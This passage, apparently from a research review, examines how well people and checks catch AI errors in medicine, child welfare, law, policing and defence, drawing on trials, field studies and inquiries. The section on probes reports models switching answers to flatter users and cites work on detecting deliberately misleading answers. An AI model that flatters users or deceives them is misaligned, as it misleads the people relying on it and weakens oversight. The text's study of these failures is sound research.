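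A second check seems to be valuable when it adds outside information. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compared several ways of correcting made-up answers and found that only methods using outside knowledge corrected a substantial share, about 20 per cent. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, accuracy rose from 87.7 to 91.3 per cent when the model's least confident verdicts were sent to people who saw only the evidence the model had found online.

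In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about a story that the judges could not read. The models could quote the story to support their claims, and software checked the quotations against the text. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without debate.

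This is a large gain, but the set-up favoured debate. Only the debaters had read the story, so each accurate quotation gave the judges new information. Jain and colleagues summarise earlier trials as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know more than the judge. Two models arguing over whether a patient will respond to a drug have no such quotations to offer, and the more persuasive one may win even if it is wrong.

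### How often models make the same mistake

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The best model was right on 90.5 per cent of questions, while a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a lawyer who didn't already know the answer would have had no way to tell which model was right.

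Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly described a direct connection between them. More accurate models also tended to share more of their mistakes. Replacing a weak checking model with a better one could therefore help less than its accuracy suggests.

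*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers to difficult science questions and repeated them consistently when asked again. Users would not detect these errors by repeating the question or comparing the models' answers. The study used only 46 questions, too few to show how common such errors are.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) directly measures this kind of common-mode failure by dividing the number of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer by the number on which at least one of them is wrong. Suppose models A and B each get 10 of 100 questions wrong. Five of those questions are the same, and on four of the five the models give the same wrong answer. At least one model is wrong on 15 questions, so the measure is 4/15, or 27 per cent.

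Someone who relies on model A and uses model B as a check needs to know how often B repeats A's errors, because only A's errors can harm her. B gives the same wrong answer in 4 of A's 10 errors, so 40 per cent of them appear confirmed. If the models failed independently and chose at random among three wrong options, B would repeat only about 3 per cent of A's errors.

### Errors that nobody could label

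Researchers can train and test a detector, such as a probe, only on errors that someone has recognised. This is a serious objection to using one for errors that people can't see. Suppose radiologists label 1,000 AI scan reports, of which 100 are wrong. They recognise 80 of the errors and mark the other 20 wrong reports as right. A perfect probe would flag all 100, and the test would count 20 of those flags as false alarms. A probe that had learned to predict the radiologists' opinion would flag only the 80 and get a perfect score. The developers would choose the second probe, which misses every error that the radiologists miss.

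A probe that detects one kind of error may miss another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds, including logic, fiction and facts about the world. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but they did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 55 per cent) when a model had changed its answer to agree with the user. Users are especially unlikely to notice these errors because the answer matches what they already believed. Naboulsi notes that in Wen and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on deliberately misleading answers did not generalize to answers that became misleading as an unintended result of training.

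Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all these kinds of statement together did well on each of them. A general signal of truth can therefore exist even when a probe trained on one subject fails to find it. But the researchers needed labelled examples of flattering answers to find the signal, and nobody can label examples of a kind of error that no one has discovered.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that even the model's internal state often lacks the information needed to separate right from wrong answers. Cheang and colleagues' results fit this view. They trained probes on labeled examples of the false associations, but the probes still missed most of these at a tolerable false alarm rate. More labels would not solve this if the model's activations are nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

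The objection is weaker when someone other than the user can supply the labels. A junior doctor on the night shift can't see the tumour that the program missed, but a specialist with earlier scans may find it the next morning. Developers can train a detector on the specialist's labels and use it on later night shifts. Researchers can sometimes get labels without knowing the right answer. For the flattering answers, Ying and colleagues only had to compare a model's answers before and after the user stated an opinion. These labels show that the model changed its answer, but not whether its first answer was right.

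Another reply is to train the detector on easy cases and test it on hard ones. Obeso and colleagues did something close to this when they trained probes on short trivia answers, which are easy to label, and tested them on long texts. Much of the probes' ability carried over, though their AUROC was about 10 percentage points lower than that of probes trained on long texts. The test still required labels for the long texts.

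A stricter test would use cases whose answers become known only later. A hospital could run a probe on every scan report, store the scores where no doctor sees them, and wait two years. Suppose specialists had accepted 1,000 reports as clear, and 10 turned out to have missed a tumour. If the probe had flagged 6 of those 10 and 5 per cent of the rest, it would have detected something the specialists did not. But 6 out of 10 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the hospital would need many more cases. It would also have to follow up patients whose scans seemed clear, or it would learn only about tumours that later caused symptoms.

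Waiting for outcomes helps less with the drug forecast, because outcomes could show whether high probe scores go with worse forecasts on average, but often not which forecasts were wrong. A probe may also find little, because if nothing in the patient's data determines whether the drug will work, the model's activations can't contain the answer either.

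## Field trials and observation of systems in use

Researchers studying an AI system in ordinary use have not planted its errors, so they don't start with a list of them. Some errors become apparent later from what happens to the patient or defendant, but the decision itself often determines which people's outcomes can be observed.

Suppose a program labels 1,000 defendants as likely to miss their court date if released on bail. A judge follows the label for 800 of them and keeps them in jail. She releases the other 200, and 160 of those come to court. The label was therefore wrong for at least 160 people. Nobody can find out how many of the 800 would also have come, because they were never released.

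| Share of the jailed defendants who would have come to court | Wrong labels among the 1,000 | Share of wrong labels the judge overrode |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 160 | 100% |
| 40% | 480 | 33% |
| 80% | 800 | 20% |
| 100% | 960 | 17% |

The court's records are the same in every row, but in the first the judge catches every error, and in the third she does no better than she would by releasing 200 people at random.

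Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The hidden errors are about the people the court jailed in bail decisions and the people the clinic sent home in cancer screening. An analyst can't assume that the jailed defendants resemble the released ones, because the judge presumably released those who seemed safest, perhaps for reasons that aren't in the file.

### A fault in child-welfare scores

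A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to identify wrong outputs without waiting for outcomes. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored each report from 1 to 20, using records such as the family's earlier contact with welfare services and the courts. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home was 18 or more, the program labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

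For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen up to December 2017. Most pairs matched or were close, but some cases had gained or lost the mandatory label by mistake.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of all the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that should not have had the label. In other words, they departed from 43 per cent of the wrong labels. They investigated about 71 per cent of the cases that deserved the label, so they probably departed from about 29 per cent of the right labels as well. (Taken together, these rates suggest that roughly a third of the labels were wrong, so errors were not rare.)

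On the bell-curve model used earlier, wrong labels looked only about 0.4 standard deviations more suspicious to staff than right ones, less than half the figure for the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that many wrong labels were nearly right. Staff would have little reason to object to a score of 18 for a case that should have scored 17.

Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. When investigation should have been mandatory, staff were about as likely to investigate if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as if it was correct.

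Staff could do this because they had other evidence. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. They also had experience making these decisions without a score. The program didn't display its reasons or inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered the fault if they had seen the inputs, but might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the records.

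In these cases, staff could check the score against other evidence on the screen, as in Skitka's flight simulator. The fault corrupted only the score, so the study provides little information about scores that are calculated correctly but wrong about a child. If the county's records contain no sign of danger and the caller doesn't mention any, staff have nothing to suggest that a low score is wrong.

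Staff may also have gone against wrong scores without recognising them as wrong. Before the program existed, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory. Staff who ignored the scores and used their own judgement would therefore have investigated many of the underestimated cases. The rate rose to 71 per cent after the program was introduced, so staff did not ignore the scores altogether.

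That rise is hard to explain in cases where the screen showed a low score, because staff never saw the label that was supposed to cause it. One possible explanation is that the recalculated scores used later versions of the records. For example, officials might have identified a different person as the perpetrator after the call. If investigations sometimes led to such changes, the recalculated score would partly reflect the decision to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the faulty queries.

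When investigators visited families whose cases had been shown with a score of 11 to 15, they opened a welfare case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that staff had good reason to send someone. But staff dropped about 40 of every 100 underestimated cases in this score range, and no investigator visited those families as a result of the call. The selective labels problem therefore remains for these cases, in which a low score may have done harm.

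People don't always correct errors in both directions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier study in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence the state's guidelines recommended. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were too low.

### Cancers that appear between screening rounds

Breast screening researchers can address the problem differently, by randomly assigning women to two procedures and waiting for the results. In the Swedish MASAI trial, almost 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. In the AI group, a program sent scans it rated low-risk to one radiologist and scans it rated high-risk to two. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

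An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Nobody can tell that anything is wrong when the radiologist clears the scan. The error comes to light months later, when the woman finds a lump or has a scan for another reason. In *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says researchers use interval cancers as a substitute for breast cancer deaths, which take much longer to assess.

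*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the trial's final results in January 2026. The table also includes the number of cancers found at screening and the change in workload, which Sánchez takes from an earlier analysis.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
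| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

Sensitivity here is the share of these cancers that screening found. With AI, it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 per cent. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared.

The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI support as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and they could. The trial therefore gives good evidence that halving much of the human reading did not raise the rate of interval cancers by much, but it does not establish that AI support lowered the rate.

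The rise in sensitivity should also be interpreted with care. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Even at the favourable end of the plausible range, the fall would be about 0.6. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some would have been found then, perhaps at a later stage, and some might never have caused illness. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

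An interval cancer also doesn't prove that someone misread the scan. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked again at the earlier scans of 46 women with such cancers and judged 17 per cent to be clear misses and another 22 per cent to have had slight but significant signs. In 41 per cent they could see nothing even in hindsight. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found potential misses in 31 per cent of 119 Swiss cases and no visible abnormality in the other 69 per cent.

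If those proportions held in Sweden, only about 25 to 32 of the roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group would have been visible to a radiologist at screening. Better reading could not have caught the others, some of which may not have existed yet, so the interval cancer rate is a rough measure of reading errors. It also leaves out slow-growing tumours that radiologists miss in one screening round and find in the next.

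An AI reader might pick up some cancers that radiologists can't see. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that an AI reader flagged 25 per cent of scans from women who later had an interval cancer. But it marked the cancer's exact location in only 58 per cent of those flagged scans, or about 15 per cent of all the scans. When it marks the wrong place, a radiologist can reasonably check there, find healthy tissue, clear the scan and still miss the cancer.

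*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes a similar problem with a program in ordinary use, among women with previous breast surgery or clips left by a biopsy. Eighteen had a clear screening result followed by a cancer diagnosis, after a median of 239 days. The program had given ten of the screening scans an intermediate or high risk score, but had marked the right place in only three. Half of the 18 cancers were found by MRI scans that the women were having because of their high risk. A clinic that didn't offer MRI would have found these cancers later, and its figures would have looked better.

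MASAI compares two complete procedures, so it can't show how often radiologists recognised that the program was wrong. Its results also come from one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with mostly experienced radiologists. England launched a much larger trial in November 2026, which is expected to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

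### Failures that no single patient reveals

Doctors can sometimes see an outcome regardless of what the program predicted. A patient who develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, becomes ill whether or not an alert goes off. Researchers could therefore use the records of 38,455 hospital stays to check the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

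Staff had been using the model without anyone recognising how badly it performed. One doctor may see too few cases to tell. If she treats three patients with sepsis in a month and the model catches a third of all cases, she has about a 70 per cent chance of seeing it catch at least one. She will also see it miss some, but every warning system misses some. She can recognise an individual miss once the patient is obviously ill without knowing that the model misses most cases.

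Complete outcome data can also measure the wrong thing. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that selected patients for extra care, using past spending on health care as a measure of illness. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. It would have appeared accurate if checked against spending. When the researchers simulated a version based on illness itself, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

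### Detection without AI after months of using it

If professionals lose skill while using an AI system, they will later catch fewer of its errors and may no longer be able to detect some they once could. Colonoscopy is a convenient setting for studying this loss of skill. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Software can draw a box around anything that looks like one. Nobody knows which adenomas a doctor missed, but if she examines similar patients before and after a period with the software, the share in whom she finds at least one should stay about the same if her skill has not changed.

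In a study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas before and after AI software was introduced. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies, all performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

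The researchers cautiously concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, "suggesting a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network. Many readers took this as evidence that doctors had lost their skill, but there are several objections to that interpretation.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker adds that the endoscopy department went through major changes during the study.

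The patients may have differed too. By these figures, about 734 of the later colonoscopies used AI and 648 did not, and they were not assigned at random. If doctors tended to use the software for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found lower detection after exposure when they adjusted for age and sex, but doctors could have decided when to use the software based on factors the researchers did not record.

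A Norwegian trial avoided some of these problems. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

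| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

The trial weakens the case for a general loss of skill but does not rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the data are still compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points. These doctors also gained nothing from the software in the second phase, so they may never have come to depend on it. The measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so a doctor who had stopped noticing them would score the same as before. Polyps of this size are among those that such software is best at finding.

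Even if the Polish result is entirely due to habit, it matters for patients. A doctor used to waiting for a box on the screen may look less carefully when the software is off, even if she is as skilled as before. But the remedy would differ from the one for lost skill, because a habit might change back much faster than a skill can be regained.

### Errors that survive a signature

An AI-written clinical note is hard to audit from the patient's outcome, since a patient can recover even if her record contains an invented symptom. The auditor needs to know what happened in the consultation, ideally from a recording, and compare it with both the AI's draft and the signed version. Neither the signed note nor the doctor's edits alone are enough to identify both the errors she removed and the ones she left in.

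In the trial of children's discharge documents described earlier, 20 of the 44 errors remained after the doctor signed. The trial covered only one department and two kinds of error. An allergy left out of the document might be harder to catch than either kind, because the remaining text reads normally.

Researchers often evaluate such systems without counting errors. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Only 11 dealt with documentation and administration, and all 11 required a person to review the AI's output and sign it off. Only four of these compared the output with a correct answer, using measures such as classification accuracy or agreement between scorers, while nine collected interviews, observations or written comments. One evaluation of an AI scribe in primary care, for example,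 measured how much time doctors saved and assessed how the system affected their rapport with patients, neither of which shows whether the scribe recorded doses correctly.

The delay before signing probably matters a good deal. A doctor who reads the draft while the patient is still in the room can ask about anything that looks odd. If she signs 20 notes at the end of the day, she may no longer remember whether the pain was in the left knee or the right, and so may be unable to detect an error she could easily have caught during the visit. An audit that doesn't record when doctors signed would average these two situations together.

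### How often people check

A cheaper approach is to ask users whether they check the AI's output, but their answers are weak evidence. A lawyer may not admit that she doesn't check citations, because that would be admitting to a breach of duty. "Checking" can mean reading the answer twice or opening every source. People also probably remember the checks that found errors better than the many that found nothing. Above all, users can't report errors they didn't notice, so a survey can't produce a detection rate even if everyone answers honestly.

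Questions about trust have the same weakness. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on participants' self-reports, and fewer measured what participants did.

Software logs are better than surveys because they can record whether users opened a source, how long they spent on the page and what they changed. Suppose a log shows that users open the source for 30 per cent of answers, and that opening it reveals 80 per cent of the errors in those answers. If wrong answers look no more suspicious than right ones, users will catch 24 per cent of all errors. Nearly all of the same users might truthfully say in a survey that they check regularly.

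But a log of actions doesn't show whether the actions were right. The Allegheny hotline's records show that staff overrode 34 per cent of mandatory labels. A team with excellent judgement could produce that figure, and so could a team that overrode labels at random. Only the recalculated scores showed that staff overrode 43 per cent of the wrong labels and about 29 per cent of the right ones. Hospitals that track how many alerts lead to action have the same problem, because staff who act on every alert, including the false ones, will get a perfect score.

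Researchers can also record where people look. Sánchez describes an experiment that tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers as they read 60 examinations. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. Eye tracking is about as close as anyone can get to a direct record of checking, but a radiologist can look straight at a tumour without recognising it.

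### How the field results compare with the experiments

The eye-tracking experiment suggests that AI support ought to make screening more dangerous, while MASAI found no increase in interval cancers. The two results are compatible if the program misses few cancers. Suppose it misses 10 of every 100, and the readers' sensitivity on those 10 drops from 71 to 39 per cent. The readers then miss about 3 more cancers. If the program's marks raise their sensitivity on the other 90 by 4 percentage points, the extra detections slightly outnumber the extra misses. The experimenters filled their test with difficult cases and AI errors, so it measured the size of the loss well but gave little evidence of how often it would occur.

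The hotline staff also did better than many laboratory participants, at least when scores were too low. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did much worse when the ratings were wrong than when they were right, whereas hotline staff investigated the most serious cases about as often regardless of the score shown. The staff had other information besides the score, and the county did not expect them to follow it in every case. Staff hired after the program arrived might not do as well, because they would have less practice reading the records without it.

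In colonoscopy, the software helped less in ordinary use than in a trial. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which it raised adenoma detection from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it. The two studies counted different things, and doctors in a trial may check the areas the software marks more carefully than they do in ordinary practice.

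The sepsis model is the clearest case of people doing worse than we would expect from experiments. In an experiment, someone knows which outputs are wrong and counts them. The hospitals had the outcomes in their records, but each doctor saw only her own patients, so looking more carefully would have done little to reveal the model's errors.

Field studies also depend on organisations that let outsiders study them. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that faults like the one in Allegheny County are not uncommon, but organisations are rarely open about them. A county that shares its records may well have better-trained staff with better access to evidence than one that doesn't, so its staff may catch more errors than is typical.

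## Case reports and official inquiries

Organisations that keep researchers out may still have to explain themselves to a court or an official inquiry. Judges and inspectors can obtain emails, drafts and witness statements, so they can often establish who saw what and when. But an investigation begins only after someone notices that something went wrong.

### Errors that a search would have exposed

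The best-known English judgment on invented citations is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A man challenged the council for refusing him temporary housing, and his barrister's written case relied on five earlier rulings that did not exist. One citation used the reference number of a real ruling about a charity's business rates. The barrister could have found the mismatch on the National Archives website, which publishes judgments for free, or in a law library.

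The council found the error easily, but the people responsible for it were slow to accept that it was serious. The council's solicitor looked for the five rulings, could not find them, and wrote to the man's lawyers on 4 February 2025. Their reply a month later referred to "cosmetic errors". The solicitor in charge of the law centre acting for the man did not realise that the rulings did not exist until a hearing on 3 April, 58 days after the council's letter.

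The court never established that an AI system had produced these citations. The barrister denied using one for her research but later suggested she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were.

A second case in the same judgment is clearer. A client suing a Qatari bank for £89.4 million admitted that he had used AI tools for legal research, and his solicitor relied on the results without checking them. Of the 45 citations they gave the court, 18 were to rulings that did not exist. One of these was attributed to the judge who was reading it. Many of the other 27 rulings did not contain the passages quoted from them or did not support the argument. A quick search would have exposed the 18, but finding the other mistakes required reading the real rulings.

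All of these are unchecked errors for a lawyer, but that is less certain for someone without one. The judgment also describes a taxpayer who gave a tribunal nine invented rulings that a friend had supplied. She did not know about the free websites for looking up rulings, so she may have been unable to recognise the error even though the check was simple.

Several professionals can miss the same invented citation. According to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026), the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, cited two non-existent rulings when opposing an appeal against extradition. A junior barrister repeated them in a second document. Nobody noticed that the rulings were fake when the court considered whether to let the appeal proceed, although it had the citations before it. Each reader may have assumed that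 an earlier one had looked them up.

A document may still contain errors after someone finds some in a draft. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer in Louisiana whose clerk caught invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

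West Midlands Police made an equally checkable error before a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in November 2025. In a report to the local safety advisory group, the force said that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham in November 2023. West Ham's list of results would have shown that no such match took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) writes that an interviewee traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The force's intelligence unit could have checked the claim, but not all the material in the report had gone through it.

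The force's report was for a meeting on 24 October. The chief constable told MPs in December that the claim was wrong and, according to The Jewish Chronicle, blamed "social media scraping". Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle* reports that he later blamed a single Google search, and admitted only on 12 January that the claim had come from Copilot. The force therefore took up to 38 days to admit the error and 80 days to admit its source. The chief constable may have believed his first explanation, since he told MPs he was passing on what he had been told. Someone who has to answer for a document may not know which parts of it came from an AI system.

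The advisory group had already advised on 16 October that Maccabi fans should get no tickets, and the police briefing that day did not mention the invented match. The error may still have helped to confirm the ban, because the group planned to use the written report to reconsider the question from the beginning. Some headlines, such as that of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, overstate the match's role by attributing the decision to ban the fans to it.

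The invented match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed. Another was the force's claim that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river in Amsterdam. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. Removing Copilot would therefore have left most of the listed errors in place. The invented match may have attracted so much attention because anyone could disprove it with a fixture list, whereas checking the other claims meant asking the Dutch police.

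The ban was based on the force's prediction of disorder if the supporters came. Nobody can check that prediction in the same way, because the ban kept the supporters away. Similarly, when a doctor doesn't prescribe a drug because a model predicts that it will fail, nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

### Errors hidden from the person who had to act

In 1999 the Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed that a branch should have held more cash than it did. The sub-postmaster who ran the branch could count the cash and go through her receipts, but she couldn't see whether a software fault had created the shortfall. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A sub-postmaster accused by the Post Office therefore needed evidence that only the Post Office and Horizon's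 supplier, Fujitsu, could easily obtain, because they controlled the technical records.

In December 2019, about twenty years after Horizon was introduced, the High Court found that faults in the system could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office could have recognised this much earlier from the evidence it already had. The sub-postmaster could not detect the wrong output, and the Post Office, which prosecuted her, did not check it. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who called the affair "a scandal about the gross failure of management".

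An accounting system can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong in most of the cases that lead to an accusation. Suppose that in one year, across 10,000 branches, 10 sub-postmasters each steal a large sum and the software wrongly shows a large shortfall at 50 other branches. The software is correct for 99.5 per cent of branches, yet 50 of the 60 people under suspicion are innocent. If investigators treat each case separately and remember only that the software is usually right, they will suspect the person every time, and each conviction will look like further evidence that the software works.

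During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system misclassified two coalition aircraft as threats, and three people died. A Patriot operator sees an aircraft only as a radar track, which the system can label as friendly, unknown or hostile based on its speed, location, electronic emissions and response to an identification signal. According to Kahn and colleagues, in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents a person confirmed the attack after the system had misidentified the target.

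Information from another radar or aircraft might have exposed the mistake. A US Navy training manual for a similar system warned that identification equipment could malfunction and told crews to get as many air units as possible on the contact. The Army preferred automatic operation because it was faster, and critics found that its training emphasised drills over judgement. These mistakes were hard to overlook afterwards because aircraft did not return. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed them in 2005 and blamed a series of human and machine failures, including problems with the system's displays and software.

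Kahn and colleagues treat these incidents as examples of automation bias. That description fits an operator who disregarded evidence that the aircraft was friendly, but not one who had only a wrong label and too little time to ask anyone else.

Teaching operators to trust a system less can also be dangerous. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The Navy trained its crews to rely on their own judgement. The ship's system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

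In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) acted without the pilots' approval. It pushed the aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. When that sensor wrongly showed a dangerously steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was not about to stall.

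A Lion Air flight crashed on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The pilots could see and feel the nose dropping, but they could not easily tell why. Boeing had not properly explained its new software, MCAS, to them, and they had little time to work out what was happening. Comparing the two sensors' readings would have revealed the fault before MCAS acted.

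The Horizon, Patriot and 737 MAX errors therefore belong with the tumour missed on a night shift, which someone better placed could have recognised.

### Allegations about a surgical navigation system

*When the Safeguard Fails*, by the blogger rawveg, summarises a February 2026 Reuters investigation into medical devices that use AI. One was TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where anatomical landmarks are during sinus surgery. Court filings describe two patients in Texas who suffered carotid artery injuries and strokes during such operations, in 2022 and 2023. One lawsuit alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" the surgeon.

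These are allegations, not findings. If they are true, the surgeon may have seen a plausible but wrong position on the display while bone or tissue hid the artery. Comparing the display with a landmark he could see directly might have exposed the error. Otherwise, the first sign could have been the bleeding, and that outcome feedback would have come too late to help the patient.

Before TruDi's maker added AI in late 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In the following four years, it received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 injuries. This increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the AI hurt anyone. If surgeons used the system in about 12 times as many operations after the change, the number of reports per operation would have stayed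 roughly the same.

The maker has a serious defense. A report of this kind shows only that the device was in use when something went wrong, and injury to the carotid artery was a risk of sinus surgery long before AI. Publicity about AI may also encourage people to report problems. But a surgeon who blames himself for an injury may never report the software.

### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

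Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about material that AI systems invented. It listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The database includes some cases in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved, and Charlotin says it does not cover every fake citation.

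The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why such counts are too low. Many invented citations go unnoticed. Judges do not mention all of those that someone notices. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts, and these are rarely in the legal databases that people search. In simplified form,

recorded cases = E × s × w × p

where E is the number of filings with invented material, s is the share in which someone spots it, w is the share of those that a judge writes about, and p is the share of those decisions that the database's contributors can find.

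Suppose 10,000 filings contain invented material, someone spots it in 40 per cent of them, judges mention 25 per cent of those in decisions, and contributors find 30 per cent of the decisions. The database gains 300 cases. If lawyers halve the number of bad filings the following year, but opponents spot the material in 80 per cent of them and the other rates stay the same, the database still gains 300.

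Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, but the same difficulty makes this decline hard to interpret. Lawyers may have started checking more carefully, or judges may have grown tired of writing about such cases.

Comparisons between groups are also unreliable. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classifies 64 per cent of British entries as involving people or companies without lawyers and 18 per cent as involving lawyers. Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors. For example, opponents may check an unrepresented person's citations more often. Comparing AI tools is even harder. Vaquill found that the tool was only "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries involving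 lawyers.

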